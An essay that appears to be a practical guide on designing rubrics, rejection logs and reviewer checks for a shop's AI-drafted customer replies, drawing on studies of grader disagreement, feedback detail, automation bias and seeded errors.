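OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. It shows what experts can do with far more time and money. The UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* page, which documents a version of the test, reports 5,000 realistic conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part.

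Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader decides whether a response meets each one, adds up the points and divides by the maximum possible. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which reused the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, found a median of 12 criteria per question. About 30% of the criteria described something the answer should avoid, as the shop's refund criterion does.

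HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria" that apply across many conversations, and physicians checked how consistently their colleagues could use them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. For 22.5% of the pairs of response and criterion, the physicians disagreed about whether the response met the criterion. HealthBench's developers calculated agreement differently and got 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a grading model.

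The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement doesn't come mainly from a few harsh graders. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of that variation, but at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Rewording the most disputed criteria would therefore probably help only a little. These criteria were already fairly specific, though, and rewording might do much more for a rubric that included "unhelpful".

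Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This is another reason for the shop to put the order beside the draft, ideally before arguing over wording. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell settled differences of opinion from verdicts that would change on another day.

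They also found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because a response counts as borderline when physicians' verdicts on it are mixed, but the pattern held in a check designed to account for that. This suggests that the shop's rulings on borderline cases will be more useful than further examples of obvious failures.

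OpenAI's successor test relies on more checking per example. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of that test, at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases. The shop couldn't review 1,000 drafts a week that thoroughly, but it could do something similar for the 30 drafts it uses to settle the rubric.

### Choosing the form of the verdict

Before freezing version 1, the shop has to decide how reviewers will give their verdicts. Pass or fail is the natural choice, since a reply either goes out or doesn't. A scale from 0 to 4 would need borderline rulings for each of the four boundaries between scores, and the shop would still have to decide which scores are good enough. But scales can record near misses, and some qualities are better measured as numbers. For example, Shankar and colleagues suggest tracking how word counts vary across outputs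 instead of setting a rigid limit. A program can count the words, so reviewers don't need to.

EvalGen used a single overall verdict because it is quick, but three of its nine participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted to grade each one separately. The stronger evidence for separate criteria comes from automated grading. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke the evaluation of health advice into separate yes-or-no criteria and compared an automated evaluator with six medical experts. Agreement was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a method with more holistic scoring, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the comparison combined separate criteria with yes-or-no answers, so it can't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show whether human reviewers would benefit as much.

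Asking reviewers to answer a dozen questions about every draft would also require 480 answers a day from each reviewer. As a compromise, a reviewer could accept a draft with one click and reject it by selecting the criterion it fails. She would still have to think about the criteria separately, which people don't always do. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) often confused or merged their criteria, and in one case they gave mostly positive scores that seemed to reflect length and apparent effort more than accuracy. They became more familiar with the criteria over successive rounds, but not necessarily more accurate.

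Criteria can also be general or specific to a case. "The reply answers every question the customer asked" applies to all 1,000 drafts, while "The reply offers to exchange the coat" applies to only one. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses 30 yes-or-no criteria of both kinds for each medical case, with a larger share of case-specific ones for complex cases. That works for a fixed set of cases because the physicians write the criteria once and reuse them. The shop's live drafts are new every day, and writing criteria for one would take at least as long as answering the customer. It makes more sense to use general criteria for live review, with a few extra ones for subjects such as refunds, and to save case-specific criteria for the stored tests.

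The choice between weighted and disqualifying faults matters more, because with weights, courtesy can make up for a false promise. Suppose a reply gets 6 points for answering the question, 4 for explaining the next step and 3 for courtesy, and loses 5 for claiming a refund right that doesn't exist. The coat draft could score 8 out of 13, or 62%, and pass at a threshold of 60%. With a penalty of 10, it would score 23% and fail. The result depends on the size of the penalty, which is more or less arbitrary. Weights make sense in HealthBench, which compares models over thousands of conversations, but the shop has to decide whether to send a particular reply to a customer.

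Experts differ on how to combine criteria. Among Attune's users, an emergency surgeon wanted nested conditions, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points. One of EvalGen's participants wanted something in between, with some criteria an output must always pass and others it could occasionally fail. This last approach would suit the shop, which would reject any output with a false statement about money, law or safety, or with two smaller faults, such as a missing greeting and a needless paragraph.

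The rubric also needs a rule for criteria that a reviewer can't assess. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based grading, leaves such criteria out of the score by default. That is sensible when averaging scores over many answers, but in the shop it could allow a draft promising a refund to pass whenever the order record failed to load. The reviewer should therefore hold the draft until she can see the order.

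### Freezing a version and regrading a sample

Criteria drift means version 1 will eventually be wrong about something. If the shop corrected it whenever a reviewer noticed a gap, nobody could compare one month's rejections with another's.

Suppose the reviewers reject 200 of 1,000 drafts a week in March. In April the shop adds a criterion against leaving out the 30-day limit on exchanges, which was acceptable under version 1 of the criteria, and the reviewers reject 230 a week under version 2. The rise may come from the new criterion rather than from worse drafts. To check, the reviewers apply version 2 to a fixed sample of 100 drafts from March. They had rejected 20 of them under version 1, and now they reject 25. At that rate, they would have rejected 250 drafts a week in March under version 2, so April's 230 may be a slight improvement.

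Five extra rejections in a sample of 100 are too few to estimate the true share precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would put the March figure between about 220 and 310. The shop can't claim an improvement yet, but it knows the new criterion could easily account for the rise.

Regrading takes less time if reviewers grade each criterion separately. At two minutes a draft, checking 100 drafts against one new criterion takes three hours and twenty minutes. With a single overall verdict, reviewers would have to reread every draft in full, which would take more than 13 hours.

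Reviewers can also become stricter without anyone changing the rubric. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests ways of telling a changed grader from a changed system when the grader is a language model. In one test, the researchers kept the same model and scale but told the model to grade more strictly and choose the lower score when unsure between two. A human reviewer can make the same change after one bad complaint, without noticing. The shop should therefore also regrade part of the sample occasionally under the current version of the rubric. If the verdicts change while the rubric stays the same, the reviewers have changed.

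Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to teachers updating a marking scheme after seeing students' common errors, then regrading earlier work. They advise evaluators to reconsider grades after changing criteria, and note that any change to the model or prompt may make this necessary. It would be practical for the shop to collect proposed changes and issue a new version of the criteria each quarter, but to make changes for legal or safety problems immediately. Each rejection should keep its original verdict and version number, even if the shop would decide differently now. The sample also needs some recent drafts each time, because March's drafts can't contain errors that the assistant began making in June.

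### What experts know but can't state

Experienced reviewers may object that the rubric misses what they are best at. For example, a customer writes that a suit she bought in the sale for her husband's funeral arrived too late, and she wants to return it. The draft answers her correctly that sale items are exchange only, then cheerfully invites her to browse the spring collection. It meets every criterion, but no one who has worked with customers for long would send it.

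The evidence partly supports her. Shankar and colleagues found that automatic checks sometimes failed to match people's grades because participants were applying criteria they hadn't put into words, and these criteria could contradict one another. A rubric can make the problem worse if reviewers stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

The shop can deal with much of this by adding an "other" category. Any reviewer may reject a draft that meets all the criteria, as long as she marks the part that bothered her and writes a sentence explaining why. She doesn't have to state a general rule. "Advertises to a bereaved customer" is enough to reject the draft and protect this customer. If similar explanations keep appearing, the policy owner can write a criterion for the next version.

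Some explanations will stay vague, and some of the knowledge behind them will never become a criterion. An expert's instinct can also be habit. If one reviewer uses "other" twelve times in a month for replies that begin with "Hi", her colleagues can read her explanations and tell her that the shop doesn't mind that greeting. Without the required sentence, they couldn't distinguish those twelve rejections from the one about the funeral.

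Choosing "other" requires extra typing, so a hurried reviewer may select the nearest listed criterion instead. The policy owner should track how often reviewers use "other". If it accounts for a quarter of rejections, the rubric probably lacks something important. If nobody has used it for two months, she should read a few dozen rejections and check whether the stated criterion fits the draft in each.

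## What to record with each rejection

A rejection recorded without a reason doesn't show whether the draft was wrong. Suppose the shop's manager finds 200 such entries for one week in the rejection log, the stored record of each rejection. Some of the rejected drafts may have had nothing wrong with them. The reviewer may have discarded them because the customer had written again before the reviewer reached the draft, or had sent the same question twice and already had an answer. These entries look the same as the entry for a false refund promise, so the manager may conclude that the assistant got all 200 replies wrong.

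### Rejections that weren't the AI's fault

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined how often this happens in software. They drew a sample from 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests that AI coding agents (programs that write and submit code with little supervision) had sent to popular open-source projects. The sample included 353 rejected requests. Two people independently read the comments, test results and history of each request to work out why the project had rejected it.

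Of the rejected requests, 126 (35.7%) showed a clear sign that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. The projects had closed another 110 (31.2%) for workflow reasons, such as someone having already submitted the same change or the request having sat untouched for too long. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason, often because someone had closed the request without comment. The two readers agreed closely (about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, agent failures could account for anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones they caused.

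Recording the reason for each rejection matters when someone uses rejections to compare systems. The projects rejected 46% of the reviewed requests from an agent called Devin and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex, but that gap mostly disappears when only failures are counted. In the sample, 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's showed a clear failure. If those shares hold for all the reviewed requests, the projects rejected about 11% of Devin's requests and 14% of Codex's for a clear failure. If every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the figures are about 25% and 24%. These are rough estimates, and the two agents worked in different projects.

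Accepted outputs may also have had faults that were fixed during review. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 accepted requests. In 28, a reviewer had added fixes before accepting, and in another 28, the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's comments. Similarly, if a reviewer at the shop replaces the refund promise in a draft and clicks "send", a simple system will count the draft as accepted. The system should instead record a rejection with a correction.

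### What a model can do with "wrong"

A reason can be as short as "wrong" or as long as a rewritten reply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, compared what models could do with different amounts of detail.

The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a second model plant errors in them. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, changed a name or number, or flipped a logical condition. It also wrote three comments of the kind an impatient user might type, one with only the verdict that the answer was wrong, one naming the problem, and one giving the fix. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with and without the comments, and another model checked whether the planted error was gone.

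| What the model was told | Errors repaired by the larger model | Errors repaired by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Saying only that something was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. Naming the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and giving the fix raised it by about 9 and 32. People who checked a sample of the verdicts on planted errors mostly agreed with the checking model (0.81 on the same kind of scale). These numbers come with two caveats. The paper's text gives the smaller model's unaided rate as 42.7%, and the researchers tested the two vaguer comments on only 400 answers per model.

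Telling a model only that an answer is wrong can also make it less likely to fix the error. When the planted error was a reversed cause and effect, the larger model repaired 84.8% of the answers unaided and 79.6% when told they were wrong. With about 100 answers of that type, the drop may be chance, but a model told only that something is wrong may well change a part that was right.

The larger model gained little because it could find most of these errors by itself. A careful reader can spot a flipped condition in code but can't know a shop rule that the instructions leave out, so stating the fix should help the shop by more than nine points.

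### Pointing at the fault and supplying the fix

It would be convenient if reviewers only had to highlight the faulty sentence, which takes a second or two. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested something similar with text-based adventure games. A model wrote a short plan of commands, a program ran it, and the model got up to four attempts.

When the program returned an ordinary error message after a failed attempt, the two models in the experiment won 14 and 8 of 50 games. When it identified the faulty command and repeated what the model had written, they won 18 and 9. When it also listed commands that would have worked at that point, they won 36 and 29. They won 35 and 29 when the same information was written in ordinary sentences instead of labelled fields, so the format made little difference.

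The study is small, and both models are modest. A list of at most twelve valid commands also helps more than anything a reviewer could offer for a customer email, because there is no complete list of good replies. But a reviewer can state the outcome that the policy allows, such as "offer an exchange", which serves roughly the same purpose. The highlighted passage is still useful to the maintainer, who can quickly see that 18 rejections concern the same promise.

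A specific failed case also seems to be more useful than a count of failures. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model solved 27 of 30 tasks within four turns when it received cases it had handled wrongly. It solved 7 when it received only the number of hidden tests it had failed, and 8 when it was only asked to correct itself.

The rubric helps in a similar way. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On 28 difficult reasoning tasks, models solved at most about 14% in independent attempts without feedback, but up to 50% when they received a critique after each failure. They tended to fix far more of the failed requirements when the critic had the grading rubric. Some revisions fixed everything in the feedback but broke a requirement the earlier attempt had met. A reviewer who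 sends a draft back to the assistant therefore has to read the whole new draft, including the parts she had no complaint about.

All of this evidence is about repairing an output that has already failed. None of the experiments measured whether the same details prevent future errors. These details seem likely to help, because a maintainer who knows what the reply should have said has less to guess.

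### A dispute about learning from users' objections

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about feedback. They collected real conversations in which a user objected to a chatbot's answer, and had a stronger model write two replacements, one using the objection and one from the original question alone. A reward model, which scores answers, then compared the two. When it was given the objection, it scored the reply that used the objection higher 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. When it was given only the original question, it did so 19% of the time.

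Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the replacement answers. On a set of short questions, training on the answers that used the objections did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, but on longer and more complex questions it did worse in all four. They also noticed that some users praise a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused, and concluded that users' comments are a noisy signal to learn from.

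Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring instead. They had a strong model judge which of two revisions was better, one made with feedback and one without. For the larger of their two repairing models, the judge chose the revision made without feedback in 38% of pairs and the one made with feedback in 27%, and called the rest ties. They then kept only the 205 pairs in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error and the other had not. The judge chose the corrected revision in just 54.6% of these pairs and the one that was still wrong in 39%.

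The judge did better on the smaller model's revisions, choosing correctly in about 81% of 574 such pairs, probably because errors that a small model can't fix are easy for a strong judge to detect. A further test, with the larger repairing model as judge, fits this explanation. That model chose correctly in 87.7% of pairs when it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% when it had needed the feedback. The revisions made without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

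The result on planted errors is persuasive because the researchers knew which answer was right. The figures from real conversations are weaker evidence. The judge chose the revision that had addressed the user's objection in only 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller one's, but people agreed only slightly (0.24) with the model that decided whether a revision had done so. The test also favours a model that has read the objection.

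The reply also doesn't settle the question of training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, though they expect the same pattern to hold there. Both question sets that Liu and colleagues used for their trained models also rely on a model's scores, so the same bias may have affected them, but nobody has rerun that experiment with a better judge. Part of the complaint about noise also still holds. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered real objections, a model classed only 47.9% as useful to other people asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan is stating a preference rather than pointing out an error.

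The shop's reviewers have less of this problem because they apply the shop's policy rather than their own tastes. The model judge's errors are a more practical worry. If the maintainer changes the instructions and asks a model which of two replies is better, it may choose the warmer one even if it makes a false promise. It's safer to ask whether the reply still promises a refund on a sale item, but the maintainer can only ask that if someone recorded the fault.

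### What reviewers can keep up

Giving more detail takes reviewers more time, and they may get tired of doing it. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues measured both effects in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (2026). Their 136 participants had 30 minutes to review up to 100 short video clips, each with a one-sentence description. Half the descriptions contained errors. One group marked each description right or wrong, a second selected the wrong words, a third replaced them, and a fourth typed whatever they liked.

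Replacing words and writing free text took much longer than the other two methods. Free text had the highest quality scores for the first three quarters of the session, but its scores fell the most in the last quarter, to below those for selecting words and replacing words. Participants were also typing faster by then, so they were probably putting less effort into each answer. The scores for selecting and replacing words stayed steadier, perhaps because those methods draw attention to each word.

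Free text's early lead is partly due to the scoring. A yes or no could earn at most one point, while a typed answer could earn more than full marks by adding accurate details. The participants were also volunteers working for extra credit, with no stake in the result. A reviewer in the shop writes about eight corrections a day, so she may tire of typing much later than someone who reviews 100 clips in half an hour, but she has to keep doing it day after day.

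The researchers then used the feedback to fine-tune two models that judge whether a description fits a video.

| Feedback used | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text scored best for both models, and a plain yes or no did well given how little effort it takes. But only ten clips were left for testing, far too few to rank methods that differ by a few points. The standard prompt also included the participant's feedback, so with yes-or-no feedback a model could score well by repeating the participant's verdict. A good score there is weak evidence about whether bare rejections would improve an assistant's writing.

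In a further experiment, Shahriari and colleagues asked a language model to turn briefer kinds of feedback into full sentences. When people had supplied the right words, Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. When the language model had only a yes or no, it made up plausible reasons that were often wrong, and accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. The test used only ten clips, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss. The shop shouldn't ask a model to write reasons its reviewers left out.

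### The record, field by field

The shop can collect most of what it needs without asking anyone to type. Here is the record for the coat, with the source of each entry.

| Field | Who or what fills it in | Entry for the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and time | Software | Reviewer 3, Tuesday 10 March, 10:42 |
| Output | Software | The full draft, with the customer's message and the order as the assistant received them |
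| System version | Software | Model name and version, settings, instructions of 2 February, rubric version 1 |
| Criterion broken | Reviewer, one click | "The reply states a refund right that the policy does not give." |
| Passage | Reviewer, by highlighting | "You will receive a full refund within five days." |
| Correction | Software, from the reviewer's edit | "We can't refund sale items, but we'd be glad to exchange the coat." |
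| Severity | Software, from the criterion; the reviewer can change it | High |
| Where the fault lies | Reviewer, one click | Assistant |
| Suspected cause | Reviewer, optional | "Instructions have no rule for sale items" |

The output field needs a copy of everything the assistant was given. If the log only links to the order and someone later corrects the order, the maintainer will see a version that the assistant was never given. The software should save the same information for accepted drafts, so that the maintainer can tell how common an error is. Eighteen false promises in 30 drafts about sale items would be a much more serious problem than 18 in 600.

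The system version has to cover the instructions as well as the model, since the shop will change the instructions far more often. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a rejection from March describes a fault that the shop fixed in April. The World Bank's feedback tool lists no field for the model's version or for the reviewer. It also keeps only one entry per case, so a later verdict replaces the earlier one. This avoids duplicates, but if two reviewers disagree about a draft, the shop will want to keep both verdicts.

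In the same tool, reviewers give an overall verdict and can rate the classification, explanation and evidence separately, because a correct label may come with a misleading explanation. The shop could handle mixed cases more simply by letting reviewers record several faults under one rejection. If a draft promises a refund and also gives the number of the closed phone line, the reviewer should record both. Otherwise the maintainer may fix the refund rule and never hear about the phone number.

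Severity should describe what would have happened if the reply had gone out. The criterion gives a sensible starting value, and false statements about money, law or safety should start at high. A reviewer can lower the value for a trivial sum or raise it for a smaller fault that would have hurt someone, such as advertising the spring collection to a widow.

### Fault and cause

The field for where the fault lies does the job that Peralta and colleagues had to do by hand afterwards. Four choices are probably enough:

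- the assistant, including its instructions and the documents it draws on;
- the shop's own records or policy, such as a wrong delivery date in the order;
- something that happened after the draft, such as a second message from the customer;
- can't tell.

The coat rejection belongs under "assistant" even though the model may have followed its instructions, because the shop can fix those instructions. A rejection caused by a wrong delivery date should go to whoever maintains the order records. It should stay in the log but not count against the assistant. "Can't tell" has to be an acceptable answer, or reviewers will blame the assistant by default.

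The suspected cause is a guess, even when the reviewer can see the instructions, so the log should label it as one. When the maintainer confirms the cause, she should record it in a separate field and leave the reviewer's guess unchanged.

The evidence so far suggests that models aren't reliable enough to fill in the cause on their own. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) tested how well models diagnose faulty attempts at mathematical problems. Even commercial models were less than 65% accurate at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones. Many could point to a wrong step near the fault but still miss where the error started. Diagnosing a customer reply may be easier than diagnosing a long calculation, and a model's suggestion could save the maintainer some time, but she should check it before acting on it.

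### When to ask for a sentence

If the clicks and highlighting take half a minute per rejection, recording eight rejections a day takes each reviewer four minutes, and with separate queues the mean wait rises from 50 minutes to about 54. A compulsory three-minute written explanation would take 24 minutes a day and raise the wait to about 80. Reviewers would also soon start pasting in the same few words.

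For the nineteenth false promise about a sale item, a written explanation adds nothing to the criterion, the passage and the correction. The form should ask for a sentence only when those fields leave something out:

- the reviewer chose "other";
- the fault lies outside the assistant, or she can't tell where it lies;
- she changed the severity;
- the criterion is new, and the shop has fewer than, say, ten examples of it.

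If that covers 50 of the week's 200 rejections and each sentence takes a minute, the whole team spends 50 minutes a week on them. The reviewer should write the sentence while the draft is still on her screen, because by Friday she may remember that the reply to the widow felt wrong but not which line bothered her.

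## Checking the reviewers and choosing what they review

Even a complete entry in the rejection log records one person's judgement. If a reviewer rejects a correct reply because she misremembers the exchange policy, the maintainer may rewrite an instruction that was right. If she misses a false promise, the log contains nothing about it and the assistant looks better than it is. The shop can look for both problems by comparing reviewers and by giving them drafts whose faults it already knows.

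### How often two reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 drafts without seeing each other's verdicts.

| | Second reviewer rejects | Second reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer rejects | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reviewer accepts | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 drafts, or 85%, but two people who accept most drafts will often agree even if they choose at random. The first reviewer rejects 15% of drafts and the second rejects 20%. If their choices were unrelated, they would both reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of drafts and both accept 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so they would agree on 71%.

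Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48.

These reviewers' agreement was about halfway between chance (0) and perfect (1). They agreed on only 20 of the 50 drafts that at least one of them rejected. With only 200 drafts in total, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.65.

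Kappa also depends on how common rejections are. If two reviewers each rejected five of the 200 drafts but never the same one, they would agree on 95% of drafts, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Comparing kappa between a month with many bad drafts and a month with few can therefore be misleading. To measure agreement among all five reviewers, the shop can use a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when only some of them have read each draft.

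A second reading of 200 drafts, at eight minutes each, takes about 27 hours, or more than two weeks of the team's time for analysis. Rereading 20 drafts a week would take less than three hours a week and cover all 200 in ten weeks.

### What to do about disagreements

Kappa doesn't show which reviewer is right, so the two reviewers should go through the 30 disputed drafts together, with the orders and the rubric in front of them, and look for patterns.

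Perhaps 14 of the 20 drafts that only the second reviewer rejected leave out the 30-day limit on exchanges. If the first reviewer hadn't noticed that the new version of the rubric requires replies to mention the limit, she needs training. If both reviewers know the criterion "The reply answers every question the customer asked" but each sometimes counts a polite aside as a question, the problem is the wording. Or they may agree on what the draft and the rubric say but disagree about whether a cheerful sign-off suits a customer with a complaint. More training won't remove that disagreement, because it is a difference of values.

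Some disagreement between reviewers may come from each reviewer's own inconsistency, which will show up when they regrade old drafts. A reviewer who reverses five of her 20 earlier verdicts would probably disagree with a colleague about as often, even if they had the same standards.

The reviewers shouldn't vote on whether the policy gives a refund, because they can look it up. The log should keep both verdicts on the cheerful sign-off, even after the policy owner rules on it. Customers may well be divided about the sign-off too, and if the log records a three-to-two split as a plain rejection, anyone who uses the log later will think the case was clear.

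Majority voting can also make a group of reviewers worse at catching errors than a single reviewer. Suppose each reviewer notices a subtle fault 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three will catch it only 22% of the time, because at least two people have to notice it. If one rejection is enough to stop the draft, the three will catch the fault 66% of the time, though they will also stop more good drafts.

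Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, used data from students who classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. So when two people have read a draft and only one rejects it, the shop should hold the draft until someone has checked the reason for the rejection.

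### Seeded errors

Agreement between reviewers can't reveal a fault that they all miss. To detect such faults, the shop needs to place known bad drafts, called seeded errors, among the ordinary ones. The share of bad drafts that a reviewer rejects is her catch rate.

Suppose each reviewer gets one seeded draft a day for ten weeks, and one of them catches 35 of her 50. Her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. If the whole team catches 175 of 250, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 64% to 75%, assuming the reviewers are similar. After ten weeks, only the team's rate is precise enough to use in planning.

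A reviewer who rejected every draft would score 100% on this test, so the shop also needs drafts that it has carefully checked and knows to be acceptable. It can use these to measure the false rejection rate, which is the share of acceptable drafts that a reviewer rejects.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count. If the shop seeds only typing errors, its catch rate will look good but won't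 show whether reviewers catch false refund promises.

The shop can make realistic seeds by taking old rejected drafts from the rejection log, changing the names and products, and putting them back in the queue. But the log contains only errors that a reviewer caught, so these seeds will be too easy on average. The shop should add errors from customers' complaints, which are the ones reviewers missed. It should also include some subtle seeds, with one wrong clause in an otherwise excellent reply. The software must stop seeded drafts from reaching customers, even if the reviewer accepts them.

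Reviewers should know that the shop uses seeded errors, roughly how often, and what happens to the results. They shouldn't know which drafts are seeded until they have given a verdict. The software can then tell them immediately, so they see what they missed and don't write a correction for an imaginary customer. Reviewers who expect seeds may read more carefully, which could make the measured rate too high. That is still better than keeping the seeds secret, because someone would eventually recognise one and the reviewers would have good reason to resent it.

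### Automation bias

A reviewer may miss an error partly because the machine's answer is already in front of her. Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

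Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations were all correct. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The scores cover all six cases, so the difference on the three cases with errors was probably larger. The difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better with no AI.

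*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares decisions about tutoring made with and without an AI suggestion. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes than people who saw one. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and online participants on about 76%.

An older experiment with radiologists found a bigger effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

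Other research on automation bias is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine tested online workers with nothing at stake. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first field trial, with 1,891 cases, the scores had no detectable effect on the outcomes.

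The shop's reviewers know the returns policy and are responsible for the replies, so they may do better than online volunteers. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so the shop can't assume that experience is enough and should check how many of its own seeded errors the reviewers catch.

### How attention fades

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks with a visible warning, and in two it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

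Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking the shop's reviewers how sure they are would be a poor test of their work. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked and a watch recorded signs of stress, but neither measure reliably distinguished the defects they resolved from those they missed. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the code.

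A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before.

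Reviewers of AI-written code have also become more willing to approve it over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

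Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality. The agents were improving that year, and if their code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with the same data, found no decline in the vocabulary or technical detail of the comments that reviewers did write. A manager who checked a few comments each month would probably notice nothing. Seeded errors would help the shop tell whether habit or better work explains a rise in acceptances. If acceptances rise and the catch rate holds steady, the drafts have probably improved.

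The catch rate may fall because the assistant has improved. When bad cases are rare, people are more inclined to answer "fine" and miss more of the bad ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is why the students in Epping and colleagues' data missed half of the cancerous cells when those were rare. If the shop cuts its bad drafts from one in five to one in fifty, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

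### Which remedies work

Epping and colleagues tested a remedy for the prevalence effect with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people learned immediately whether they had classified those correctly. For some people, one in five of the images with known answers showed a cancerous cell; for others, half did.

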